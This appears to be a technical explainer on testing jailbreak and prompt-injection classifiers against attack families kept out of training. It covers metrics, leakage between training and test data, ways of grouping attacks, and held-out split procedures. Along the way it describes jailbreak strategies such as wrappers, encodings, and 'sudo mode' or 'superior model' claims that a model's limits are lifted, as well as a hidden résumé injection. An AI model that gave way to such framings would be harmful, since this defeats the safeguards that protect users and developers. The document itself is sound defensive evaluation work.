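# Testing jailbreak and harmful-content classifiers on attack families they were not trained on

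## Safeguard classifiers and why familiar test attacks mislead

A safeguard classifier is a model that scores a language model's inputs or outputs and flags or blocks harmful text. Developers add these classifiers to chatbots and other products because a language model's own training to refuse dangerous requests is not reliable. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give an answer that its safeguards should prevent. Developers usually test a classifier by running it on a collection of known attacks and counting how many it flags. The count is often very high. But real attackers can use new attacks, and if most of the test attacks closely resemble those in the training data, the count mainly measures how well the classifier recognizes old ones.

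### What the classifiers read

An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the model's answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair from the AI company Anthropic. Both are language models that the team trained further for this task. The output classifier gives a score at every token (a word or part of a word) as the model writes, and the system cuts the answer off once a score passes a set level.

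Some answers look harmless on their own but not alongside the question, so an exchange classifier scores the answer together with the prompt. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the same company. It first assesses the prompt alone, then scores the answer in batches of tokens, using the whole conversation as context.

All of these need a second language model to process the text, which costs money and time. A probe is far cheaper. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The simplest probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. In symbols, p = σ(w·h + b), where h is the list of activations, w and b are values fixed in training, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model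 computes h anyway, so the probe adds almost no cost. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, used one with only 3,584 weights on a 7-billion-parameter language model.

### Harmful requests, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A harmful request asks openly for something the model should not give. A jailbreak disguises or reframes such a request. A prompt injection is an attempt to override the developer's instructions to the model, often through material the user didn't write. Narendra (2026), in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)*, gives the example of a job applicant who hides white-on-white text in a résumé, telling the employer's AI hiring assistant to recommend them. The text mentions nothing dangerous, so a classifier trained to spot dangerous topics has little to detect. Narendra tested four published guard models (language models that serve as safeguard classifiers)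 on such hidden instructions. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on attacks and on harmless text, was between 0.50 and 0.72, where 0.50 is chance. On attacks typed directly by the user, it was between 0.72 and 0.83.

Authors divide these categories differently. Narendra counts a plain dangerous question typed by a user as a direct prompt injection. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, counts the same question as a harmful request and adds a class for extraction attacks, which try to draw out hidden information such as a password in the system's instructions. Two papers that both report "prompt injection detection" may therefore have tested quite different things.

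A jailbreak has two parts that an attacker can change independently. The payload is the forbidden request, and the wrapper is the framing, disguise or encoding around it. For example, a bookshop's assistant might be told never to reveal the ending of a novel. "Who is the murderer?" is then a payload. A customer could wrap it by asking for a short play in which the detective names the murderer, or by asking the question in Welsh. Both wrappers could also be used with questions about other novels. A hundred payloads and twenty wrappers therefore make 2,000 different prompts from only 120 parts.

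Wu and Wei built a dataset around this division. They wrote pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, that share as many words as possible, and put both requests in each pair inside the same wrapper. They used 261 wrappers, of which 257 were public jailbreak templates and four were encodings. Because the wrapper is the same for both requests, a probe can tell them apart only by judging the payload. Other classifiers block certain wrappers whatever the payload. Sharma and colleagues, for example, trained their input classifier to block prompts that try to set up a code between user and model. The difference matters for testing because an attack can be new in its payload, its wrapper or both, and a classifier may handle one kind of novelty but fail at another.

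### The basic measures

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 attacks and 10,000 harmless messages and gets these counts.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 922 | 78 | 1,000 |
| Harmless messages | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the classifier flags (922 out of 1,000, or 92.2%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags (10 out of 10,000, or 0.1%). Precision is the share of flagged items that are attacks (922 out of 932, or 98.9%). Some papers combine precision P and recall R into one score, F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which runs from 0 to 1.

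Precision would be lower in real use than in the table, because real attacks are much rarer than one message in eleven. If one message in 10,000 is an attack, ten million messages contain 1,000 attacks. The classifier catches 922 of those and also flags about 10,000 harmless messages, so precision drops to roughly 8%. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) lists neglecting this effect, an error called the base-rate fallacy, among ten common errors in the field. Developers keep false-alarm rates so low because attacks are rare. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use, and their final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

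The system flags any item that scores above the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to set it. The developer picks a tolerable false-positive rate α, scores a set of harmless prompts, and sets the threshold so that only a share α of them score above it. With 1,000 harmless prompts and α at 1%, ten prompts score above the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and false positives, so a recall figure means little without the false-positive rate.

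AUC does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless item, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A classifier can have a high AUC and still miss most attacks at the threshold in use. Tehabsim and colleagues tested a detector that reads the activations of Llama-2, a chat model from Meta, on attacks that add a machine-optimised string of characters to a request. The AUC was 0.942, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false positives, recall was only 11.4%. When the actual false-positive rate rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, recall rose to 100%, because most attacks had scored above the great majority of harmless prompts but just below the original threshold.

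Attack success rate is the share of attacks that get a harmful answer from the whole guarded system. It is usually lower than the share that a classifier misses. If the language model itself refuses 50 of the 78 missed attacks in the table, 28 succeed, and the attack success rate is 2.8%. The rate also depends on who decides whether an answer is harmful. When Tehabsim's team checked 40 answers that an automated grader had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm, and the team interpreted its results only as detection of attack prompts.

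### How test attacks become familiar

Most machine-learning tests begin with a random split, in which the developer assigns each example to training or test by chance. This works when the examples are independent, but attack prompts come in families. An attack family is a set of attacks that share one underlying strategy, so that knowing some helps to detect the others. A variant is a paraphrase, translation or other small change of an existing attack. If a random split sends 80% of examples to training, a test attack from a family of ten has none of its family in training only if the other nine also landed in the test set. The chance of that is 0.2 to the ninth power, about one in two million.

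Shared templates produce many such clusters. In the automated attack generation of Sharma and colleagues, a language model can write an attack template, and further calls to the model then fill it in. This is an efficient way to make training data, but if a developer fills one template with 500 payloads and splits the results 80/20 at random, about 100 test examples will use the same template as about 400 training examples.

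Payloads also recur, often across datasets that look unrelated. Narendra compared public attack datasets by looking for identical runs of 13 words and by using a language model to measure similarity in meaning. AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, had little verbatim overlap with the other sources, but about 15% of its entries were near-paraphrases of something in them. For HarmBench, another standard list, the figure was about 10%. Payloads can also repeat within a dataset. Tehabsim and colleagues noticed that the released prompts for their character-string attack all shared a single underlying request, so they rebuilt the set with 850 different requests. Recall on Llama-2 hardly changed, from 11.4% to 11.2%. On Vicuna, another chat model, AUC fell from 0.850 to 0.745, so the single payload had inflated the earlier result.

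Deleting exact duplicates does not solve this. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) uses a random split and compares digital fingerprints of the texts to confirm that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets. Changing one character changes the fingerprint completely, so every paraphrase and every refilled template passes the check. The paper also uses a second split that reserves five whole datasets for testing. Some familiarity probably remains even there, because the attacks in JailBreakV-28K, a training dataset, were built from the requests in RedTeam-2K, one of the five test datasets.

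The same program can generate both the training and the test attacks. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) takes part of its test material from Promptfoo, a red-teaming program that generates test attacks by combining jailbreak templates with text encodings. A classifier trained and tested on the output of such a program is tested on the same templates and encodings it was trained on. Detection also depends on which language model writes the attacks. Tehabsim's team had three sets of persuasive rewordings, made by the same method but written by different models. With Llama-2 as the guarded model, the detector caught 74% of the rewordings by GPT-3.5, 68% of those by GPT-4 and 24% of those by Llama-2. The sets are very small, between 19 and 44 prompts, but the rewordings by Llama-2 were the hardest to catch on all four guarded models.

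Augmentation enlarges a dataset with altered copies of its examples. Sharma and colleagues augmented their training data by translation, paraphrase and added jailbreak techniques, which is sound practice as long as the altered copies stay in the training set. If a developer augments the data before splitting it, the French version of a training prompt can end up in the test set as if it were new. Image researchers had the same problem with a benchmark of rotated handwritten digits, which treats each angle of rotation as a separate setting. The usual version reuses the same 1,000 digits at every angle. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) regarded this as leaking test data and gave each angle its own digits.

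The last route works even when the attacks don't resemble each other. Datasets differ in layout, length, punctuation and subject, and many contain only attacks or only harmless text. A classifier that can tell which of these datasets a prompt came from can therefore label it correctly without judging the prompt itself. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time. When he kept whole datasets out of an attack detector's training, its AUC dropped from 0.996 to 0.912. Arp and colleagues found a similar problem in a malware detector. Its harmless apps came from Google's store and its malicious ones from Chinese app markets, and the address play.google.com was one of the five strongest signs of a harmless app. When both kinds of app came from Google's store, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6%. Attack datasets can also be easy because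 certain words reveal the label, and Wu and Wei found public safety datasets on which a probe came close to its best score after only 32 examples.

A detector can fail on new data for reasons other than unfamiliarity. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a public detector, protectai-v2, scored a perfect F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on JBB-Behaviors, a set of 200 examples that were new to it. The paper attributes the drop to memorisation, but that may be only part of the explanation. JBB-Behaviors consists of bare requests with no jailbreak wrapper, and Fomin found that ProtectAI's second-version detector, apparently the same model, flagged none of the plain harmful requests in his collection but caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks. A detector that looks for wrappers will miss bare requests whether or not they are new to it.

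### What the mix does to a recall figure

Return to the classifier in the table and suppose that 900 of its 1,000 test attacks were variants of attacks in its training data. It caught 98% of those, or 882. The other 100 attacks were new to it, and it caught 40% of them, or 40. Measured recall is

0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 40% = 92.2%.

Now test the same classifier on a set that is half variants and half new attacks:

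0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 40% = 69%.

If a share f of the test attacks is familiar, measured recall is f × (recall on familiar attacks) + (1 − f) × (recall on new attacks). With recall of 98% on familiar attacks and 40% on new ones, every ten-point fall in f lowers measured recall by 5.8 points, even though the classifier has not changed. Measured recall also responds weakly to progress on new attacks. If the developer doubled recall on them from 40% to 80%, the score on the original test, where 90% of attacks are familiar, would rise only from 92.2% to 96.2%.

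The two separate rates, 98% and 40%, are the useful figures. The combined 69% can't be called the true rate because it depends on f, and no developer knows what f will be in future. Someone who copies prompts from an old forum post sends familiar attacks, while a determined attacker searches for whatever the classifier misses and pushes f towards zero. A test can measure the second rate only if it contains attacks that really are new to the classifier.

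### Earlier work on held-out domains

Malware researchers ran into this problem well before anyone trained a jailbreak detector. Malware, like jailbreaks, comes in families of close relatives. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-examined two well-known detectors of malicious Android apps on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. Under ten-fold cross-validation, which splits the data at random into ten parts and tests on each in turn, the detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.83. When trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from the next two years, they scored 0.58 and 0.32. The team's explanation is that a random split puts at least one member of nearly every malware family into the training data, and one variant may be enough to reveal many others. Ordinary apps also changed over those years, so this may not explain the whole drop. An extended version, *TESSERACT* (2024),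 adds that even regular retraining may not keep such detectors consistent over time.

The error was common. Arp and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 73% had at least partial "data snooping", meaning that training used information that would not be available in practice.

In machine learning more broadly, this problem is called domain generalization. A domain is a set of data with a common origin, such as one hospital or one camera, and the aim is to do well on a domain absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz standardised the test across seven image datasets. For each domain in a dataset, they trained on the other domains and tested on the one they had held out. They found that ordinary training, done carefully, matched or beat a decade of specialised methods.

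*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) assembles ten datasets with real changes of domain. In one, a model that detects tumours in tissue slides was 93.2% accurate on slides from the hospitals in its training data and 70.3% accurate on slides from a new hospital. The new hospital's slides could simply be harder. For several other datasets, the team ruled out this explanation by training a second model on a mixture that included the new domains, and it did well on them. The ten datasets don't show how often a new domain lowers performance, because the team selected them for their large drops and describes five others with no appreciable drop.

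Fomin took the leave-one-domain-out procedure from this literature and applied it to prompt attacks, treating each dataset as a domain. A few months earlier, *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* had also separated its training and test data by source, but it used one fixed split instead of holding out each dataset in turn.

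## Deciding which attacks belong to one family

To keep a whole attack family out of training, a developer has to decide where one family ends and the next begins. Developers sort attacks by some visible property and hope that this groups together attacks where training on one helps a classifier detect the others. Testing for this directly would mean training a classifier for every combination of prompts, which is impractical with thousands of them. If the groups are too narrow, close relatives of the test attacks stay in training and the score comes out too high. If they are too broad, there are only a few groups, and each test removes a large part of the training data.

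### Four ways to group attacks

Many taxonomies group attacks by rhetorical strategy, such as playing a role, claiming authority or appealing to ethics. The main argument for this is that holding out a strategy imitates what a real attacker may well do when their usual prompt stops working, which is to try a different approach. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, built a taxonomy along these lines for MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. They sort attacks by how the prompt manipulates the model and classify the type of harm separately. Grouping by harm would mostly test a classifier on new kinds of harmful request made with familiar attack techniques. The drawback of grouping by strategy is that people have to judge which strategy a prompt uses, and their judgments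 differ.

Grouping attacks by the program that generated them needs no judgement, because the developer knows which program wrote each prompt. But it can put attacks that use the same strategy into different families. Most of the twelve "families" on which Tehabsim and colleagues tested their detectors are defined this way. Three come from one persuasion method run with different language models, two come from programs in which an attacking model keeps refining its prompt, and two add optimised strings of characters. Merging the related families leaves eight, one of which is a collection of jailbreaks found in the wild that presumably mixes many strategies.

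*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a leave-one-family-out test with four families, each named after a tool or a paper. All the attacks try to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. Mean recall on the left-out family was 99.98%, with no false positives. This is good evidence that the detector works on new tools with the same aim, but much weaker evidence that it works on new strategies, because the shared aim may be enough for it to detect every attack.

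A third option is to group by text transformation, such as translation, encoding, misspelling or unusual formatting. A program can apply each transformation, so the labels are exact, and the developer can test the same payload with and without it. This grouping covers only some attacks, since a persuasive story involves no transformation. Some transformations are also related to each other. *h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that assembles attacks from reusable parts. It produced attacks in Morse code and Pig Latin although neither was among its starting examples, and the team thinks other encodings in those examples probably suggested them. A classifier trained on one encoding may likewise detect others, so it is safer to hold out all encodings together.

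The last option is to have a clustering program group attacks with similar embeddings, instead of using human categories. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes for a text, and similar texts tend to get similar lists. In a related experiment in *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) recorded the activations of Mistral-7B, a small open language model, as it read 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 attack families. Prompts from different families, with quite different wording, often produced similar activations. Human labels may therefore separate attacks that a model processes in much the same way.

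That finding is based on a two-dimensional plot, and even 25 dimensions captured only 73% of the variation, so attacks that overlap in the plot could be far apart in other dimensions. A second experiment gives the finding some support. The team trained the model to refuse attacks, choosing the training attacks either at random or so that they were spread out across the activations. With 100 training attacks, the model refused 498 of about 2,000 benchmark prompts when the attacks were spread out and 461 when they were chosen at random. Distance between activations therefore seems to help identify redundant attacks, but only slightly.

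Clusters can also form around the wrong property. When Doumbouya and colleagues plotted embeddings of their generated attacks, they found that some clusters shared a search method and others shared a target model. Embeddings of full prompts will also reflect the payload's topic. The clusters also depend on the model that computes them. In an experiment on mathematics, Kang and colleagues found that two language models organised the same set of solutions differently.

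A developer should group attacks according to the claim they want to make, using strategy for claims about new strategies and attack program for claims about new programs. For a general test of a safeguard classifier, strategy seems the best starting point, with the program and the transformation recorded as extra labels. Embeddings are more useful for checking the groups than for creating them.

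### A worked case: four types and fifteen patterns

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) extends an earlier taxonomy to four types of jailbreak, divided into fifteen patterns. Some patterns have far more examples than others.

| Type | Patterns | Examples in total | Smallest and largest pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretending | 5 | 154 | 0 and 112 |
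| Privilege escalation | 3 | 94 | 22 and 38 |
| Attention shifting | 6 | 14 | 0 and 4 |
| Ethical appeal | 1 | 10 | 10 |

Character role play accounts for 112 of the 272 examples, and two other patterns have none. All fifteen counts are even. The team made altered copies of prompts by translating them into Spanish and back, then swapping in synonyms, so the table may count each prompt twice. If so, ethical appeal has only five independent examples.

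These numbers don't allow fifteen useful tests. The team trained classifiers on the labelled prompts, used them to label the remaining jailbreaks in its collection, and then held out, one at a time, the five patterns it considered numerous enough to test. Three of the five belong to privilege escalation: "superior model", "sudo mode" and "simulate jailbreaking". In all three, the attacker tells the model that its usual limits no longer apply because it is now a better model, is running in a special mode, or has already been jailbroken. The paper's table gives "superior model" and "simulate jailbreaking" the same description, word for word.

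If a developer holds out sudo mode, the table's 22 examples of it go to the test set, while 72 examples of the other two patterns stay in training. A classifier can learn from those 72 to treat talk of lifted restrictions as suspicious, then recognise it in the 22 test examples. The three patterns are sibling families, meaning that they have separate names but share most of what a classifier needs to learn. Hawkins and colleagues say that similar prompts in training contributed to their near-perfect scores on these patterns. Recall was lowest on ethical appeal, which has no siblings in their taxonomy.

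The remedy is to hold out all of privilege escalation at once, which moves 94 examples to the test set and leaves no related attack type in the training set. However, the taxonomy then allows only four tests, two of them on 14 and 10 examples. A developer who wants both separation and precision has to collect more attacks of the rare types, because regrouping doesn't add examples.

Moving up to a taxonomy's broader categories helps only if those categories are right, and taxonomies disagree about them. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) draws on much of the same literature and sorts jailbreak techniques into seven families, but it places several techniques differently.

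| Technique | Hawkins and colleagues | Giarrusso and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The model plays a superior AI | Privilege escalation | Impersonation |
| The model takes responsibility for its answers | Pretending | Conflicting goals |
| The model continues a given text | Attention shifting | Conflicting goals |

Both taxonomies include a family named privilege escalation, but only the first puts superior-AI prompts in it. Two developers could therefore both report recall on "unseen privilege escalation" when only one of them had removed those prompts from training. A report should list the patterns inside each held-out family as well as its name.

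### Attacks that combine strategies

So far each attack has had one label, but many real attacks need several. Giarrusso and colleagues asked 48 students to attack an Italian language model and collected 1,364 conversations, most of which received more than one technique label. Conversations that used at least one technique fell into nearly two families on average. Combined attacks used role play most often, 331 times.

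One way is to label each attack by its main technique. The MLCommons taxonomy has four families, eight categories and, at the lowest level, seventeen mechanisms, and every attack gets exactly one mechanism. Maple and colleagues leave out prompts in which no technique clearly dominates. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) applies the same system to twelve attacks to compare how often different mechanisms get harmful answers out of chat models. Giving each attack a single label suits that purpose and keeps the categories from overlapping.

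Labelling each prompt only by its main technique doesn't suit a held-out test. Suppose a customer combines the two wrappers from the bookshop example by asking, in Welsh, for a short play in which the detective names the murderer. If the play counts as the main technique, the prompt is labelled "fiction". A developer who then holds out translation will leave this prompt in the training set, and the classifier will learn about Welsh requests from it.

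A better rule is that an attack goes in the test set if any of its techniques is held out. This requires a full list of the techniques in every attack. Some collections already allow for this. 0DIN's *Taxonomies Tab*, part of a system for publishing AI vulnerability reports, lets each report carry several labels, each consisting of a category, a strategy and a technique.

The rule keeps held-out techniques out of the training data, but some attacks in the resulting test set also use techniques the classifier was trained on. If the developer holds out translation, the test set includes both plain requests in Welsh and the Welsh request for a play. The classifier may catch the request for a play because it was trained on other requests for plays. The developer should therefore report recall separately for attacks that use only held-out techniques and attacks that also use familiar ones. High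 recall on the second group alone would be weak evidence that the classifier can handle translation.

The rule can also remove a lot of training data. Holding out impersonation in the Italian collection would send 696 of the 1,364 conversations, just over half, to the test set. The loss can be larger in generated data. If a program switches each of several techniques on or off independently and equally often, holding out one removes half of the attacks from training, and holding out three removes seven-eighths. The developer can then generate more training examples without the held-out techniques. When people wrote the attacks, it is more practical to hold out one technique or group of siblings at a time.

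### New attacks from known parts

Combining known techniques is also an easy way to make new attacks. Doumbouya and colleagues represented each attack as a short program that applies several building blocks to a request. They showed a language model examples drawn at first from 22 known attacks, asked it for new programs, and added the better ones to the pool of examples. This produced 15,891 new attacks, of which 2,656 had an estimated success rate of at least 40% against one of six language models. Attacks with more building blocks generally succeeded more often. The search did markedly worse when the team replaced its specialised building blocks with two generic ones, which suggests that much of its success depended on the known techniques.

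In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) start with 67 attack techniques, most of them adapted from public sources. They are 23 strategies that can carry a request on their own, 21 additions that strengthen an attack, 17 transformations and six follow-up messages. By the team's count, these combine into more than 100 million distinct attacks, even after excluding combinations that don't work. The team adapts published attacks instead of copying them because it expects that developers have blocked the exact prompts but that the underlying mechanisms still work.

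There is good evidence that recombining known parts yields an enormous number of new attacks and that many of them work, which is enough to make the word "unseen" ambiguous. Neither work shows that every new attack is a recombination. A system that starts from a library of parts will naturally return combinations of them, so we can't use its output to estimate how often people invent something else. The h4rm3l system itself produced encodings that its examples lacked.

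If every combination works, 67 techniques make 2,211 pairs. Suppose a developer holds out one pair, a persona with a cipher, and trains the classifier on all the others. The training data still includes the persona in 65 other pairs and the cipher in another 65. To make the cipher itself unseen, the developer must remove all 66 pairs that contain it, as well as any that contain closely related techniques. Both tests are worth running. Recall on new pairs shows how well the classifier detects new combinations of familiar techniques, which attackers can generate automatically, and recall on the held-out cipher shows how well it detects an unfamiliar technique. A high score on the first test is no evidence that the classifier will do well on the second.

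Whether an attack counts as unseen also depends on how finely the developer divides techniques. If a developer splits "cipher" into ten ciphers, each one counts as unseen when the classifier has trained only on the other nine. Dividing techniques more finely makes it easier to claim that an attack is new, but it doesn't make the test harder.

### Checking a grouping

Every grouping involves judgement, so a developer should check the grouping before trusting the results. The simplest check is to have two people label the same sample of attacks independently. Maple and colleagues require their taxonomy to lead independent labellers to the same answer. If an attack can have several labels, the developer should measure agreement separately for each technique.

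Raw agreement is misleading when a technique is rare. If two people each mark five prompts in 100 as ethical appeals and never choose the same prompt, they still agree on the 90 that neither marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Here pₒ is 0.90 and pₑ is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance, on a scale where perfect agreement is 1.

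Automatic labels need the same scrutiny. Hawkins and colleagues report accuracy above 80% for the classifiers that labelled most of their jailbreaks. For a technique as rare as ethical appeal, though, a classifier that always answered "no" would probably be right more than 90% of the time. The number of examples the labeller misses matters more, because those examples stay in the training data. If 300 prompts use role play and the labeller misses a fifth of them, a classifier meant to be trained without role play will still be trained on 60 role-play prompts.

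Language models have not been reliable labellers either. Giarrusso and colleagues asked GPT-5, a 2025 model from OpenAI, to name the techniques in 91 successful attacks. Even with the taxonomy in its instructions, it recovered on average only 26% of the human labels for families and 20% one level down. The task was harder than plain labelling, because GPT-5 had to pick out the techniques likely to make the attacked model comply in its next answer. Newer models may well do better, but a developer should compare a sample of a model's labels with human labels before relying on it.

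A second check looks at how close the held-out attacks are to the training attacks. For each held-out attack x, the developer computes its embedding e(x) and finds the most similar training attack:

s(x) = the largest value of cos(e(x), e(t)) over all training attacks t.

The cosine is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and lower when they differ. The developer should compare the median of s under the family split with its median under a random split of the same data. If it is 0.93 under the random split and 0.91 under the family split, the grouping has hardly separated the attacks. A family-split median of 0.70 would be better evidence of separation. The developer should blank out the payloads before computing the embeddings, or two unrelated wrappers around the same request will look alike. It also helps to record which family each nearest neighbour comes from. If most sudo-mode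 prompts have their closest match among the superior-model prompts, the two families are probably related and should be merged. The same search will find near-duplicates, which the developer should remove whatever their labels.

Embeddings can miss a shared strategy when the wording differs, so the developer should also repeat the test with coarser groups. With the taxonomy of Hawkins and colleagues, the developer would measure recall on sudo mode first with only sudo mode held out of training, then with all of privilege escalation held out. If recall is 95% the first time and 60% the second, the classifier probably did well the first time because it had trained on other privilege escalation attacks. With the taxonomy of Tehabsim and colleagues, the developer would repeat the test with eight families instead of twelve. The developer can also repeat the test with a rival taxonomy. If one classifier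 beats another under every grouping, the ranking is fairly safe even though the recall figures differ.

The coarser test also leaves less training data. In the worked case, holding out the whole type removes 72 more examples than holding out sudo mode alone, and recall might fall for that reason. To check, the developer can train a third classifier without sudo mode and without 72 randomly chosen examples of the unrelated types. If its recall on sudo mode stays near 95%, the loss of the siblings explains the drop to 60%.

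## Building a split with no family on both sides

Once a developer has chosen the families, a short program can split the data so that no family appears in both training and test. But the program can only separate examples by their family labels, so most of the work comes before it runs. The order of the steps also matters, because a mistake in an early step affects all the later ones.

### Labels and duplicates

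Each attack needs labels for its family, payload, source and language. The family label should list every technique in the attack, for the reasons given in the previous section. The other three labels show where attacks with different family labels are still linked.

The source label should record where the text originally came from. A developer could easily train on one public safety dataset, WildGuardMix, and test on another, WildJailbreak. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) reports that both draw on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. To measure the effect of this overlap, the paper selects 412 WildJailbreak prompts that share little wording with WildGuardMix and use attack strategies absent from it. One classifier's F1 score was 0.942 on all of WildJailbreak and 0.901 on these prompts. The drop is modest, but the filter compares only wording and would miss a close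 paraphrase.

The language label matters when attack families differ in language. If every attack in a held-out family is in Spanish and the training data is in English, low recall could come from the new strategy or the new language. Counting attacks by family and language before training will reveal this problem.

The next step is to remove duplicates. Exact copies are easy to find after converting the text to lower case and making the spacing uniform. For near-duplicates, a common measure of overlap is the number of shared n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a strict version. The team dropped a test prompt if more than half of its tokens fell inside 8-grams shared with a single message in the training data, and added an exact-match check for prompts too short to contain an 8-gram.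 The two checks removed 194 of 6,532 prompts. If any prompt built on a human-written jailbreak template had matched, the team removed every prompt built on that template. This removed 18 of 114 templates but only 46 more prompts. The n-gram test also matched some short harmful prompts to harmless ones, and the team accepted these errors because it had fixed the rule before looking at the data.

Finding no matching text across a split is weak evidence that the two sides share no attack family. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) reports that the overlap between a guard model's training data and two test benchmarks fell to 0% for 10-grams, which rules out copied passages but not rewordings. A row-by-row check can also miss rows that share a topic. In *NeuroArmor* (2026), the 8,456 rows of jailbreak training data covered only 1,725 distinct topics, an average of almost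 five rows per topic. The paper reports that no identical rows appear on both sides of its split, but it makes no claim about overlap in meaning.

*Gate AI* (Goehausen and Sousa, 2026), a paper from the company Constellation Network about its own detector, groups similar prompts using a measure that tolerates small edits. Each prompt is cut into overlapping five-character pieces. The Jaccard similarity of two prompts is the number of distinct pieces they share divided by the number of distinct pieces in either. Prompts with a similarity above roughly 0.8 go into one group, and each group stays on one side of the split. Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge that this measure misses heavy paraphrase, translation and encoding. The paper's headline scores come from an ordinary random split, with the grouped split as a side check, so they are weak evidence of how the detector performs on new families.

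In jailbreak prompts, overlap in the full text mostly reflects the wrapper. If two prompts share a 1,500-character wrapper and differ only in a 60-character payload, their Jaccard similarity is about 1,500 / (1,500 + 60 + 60) = 0.93, so the program treats them as duplicates even when the payloads are unrelated. The same 60-character payload in two different wrappers scores about 0.02, so the program misses the match. It is better to compare payloads with payloads and wrappers with wrappers, using embeddings to find payloads that express the same request in different words.

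Reworded attacks can be useful in training, so the developer can keep near-duplicates and give them a shared label so that they stay on one side of the split. To check for leftover duplicates, the developer can sort the test attacks by similarity to the nearest training attack and compare recall in the top and bottom quarters. Much higher recall in the top quarter suggests leakage, although unusual attacks may also be harder to detect.

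### Splitting by family and payload

A stratified split, which gives the training and test sets the same proportion of each type of example, cannot show how a classifier handles unseen attack types, because every type in the test set also appears in training. Stratifying is good practice in most of machine learning, and *DecipherGuard* (2025), which trains a guard model on jailbreaks, stratifies its split by jailbreak type.

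A dataset with 8 families, 50 payloads and 5 variants of each pairing contains 2,000 attacks. Each attack has four siblings, which share its family and payload. Under a random 80/20 split, the chance that all four siblings of a test attack are also in the test set is about 0.2⁴, or 0.0016, so about 99.8% of test attacks have at least one sibling in the training set.

Holding out two whole families solves only half of the problem. The test set then contains 500 attacks from new families, but all 50 of their payloads also occur in training, inside other wrappers. Holding out ten payloads alone has the opposite flaw, because all eight families stay in training. The developer can hold out both at once:

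| | 40 training payloads | 10 held-out payloads |
|---|---|---|
| 6 training families | 1,200: training | 300: new payload only |
| 2 held-out families | 400: new family only | 100: both new |

The procedure looks like this:

```
INPUT: attacks, each labelled with its families, payload,
       source and language

1. Delete exact copies.
2. Give payloads that ask for the same thing one payload label.
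3. Give sibling families one family label.
4. Choose the families F and the payloads P to hold out.
   Record the choice and any random seed.
5. For each attack:
       new_family  = at least one of its families is in F
       new_payload = its payload is in P
       if new_family and new_payload:  cell = "both new"
       else if new_family:             cell = "new family"
       else if new_payload:            cell = "new payload"
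       else:                           cell = "training"
6. Move a random fifth of "training" to a cell named "familiar".
7. Check that "training" contains no family in F and no payload in P.
8. Augment "training" only, then repeat step 7.
9. Save the four test cells with a fingerprint of each file.
```

Many grouping programs put any two items that share a label into one group, then keep adding any item that shares a label with one already in the group. In this dataset every family occurs with every payload, so such a program would put all 2,000 attacks into one group, leaving nothing to split. The procedure therefore splits families and payloads separately.

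Step 6 moves 240 attacks out of training and leaves 960 to train on. These 240 come from the same families and use the same payloads as the training data, so recall on them is the reference for familiar attacks. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* describes the same step for pairs of proteins, using four-fifths of the familiar pairs for training and one-fifth for testing.

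The 300 attacks with new payloads test whether the classifier flags an unfamiliar request in a familiar wrapper, but a classifier that has only memorised the wrappers will do well on them. The 400 attacks from new families test whether it recognises a familiar request in an unfamiliar wrapper, and memorising the payloads is enough for a good score. Memorising wrappers or payloads doesn't work on the 100 attacks where both are new.

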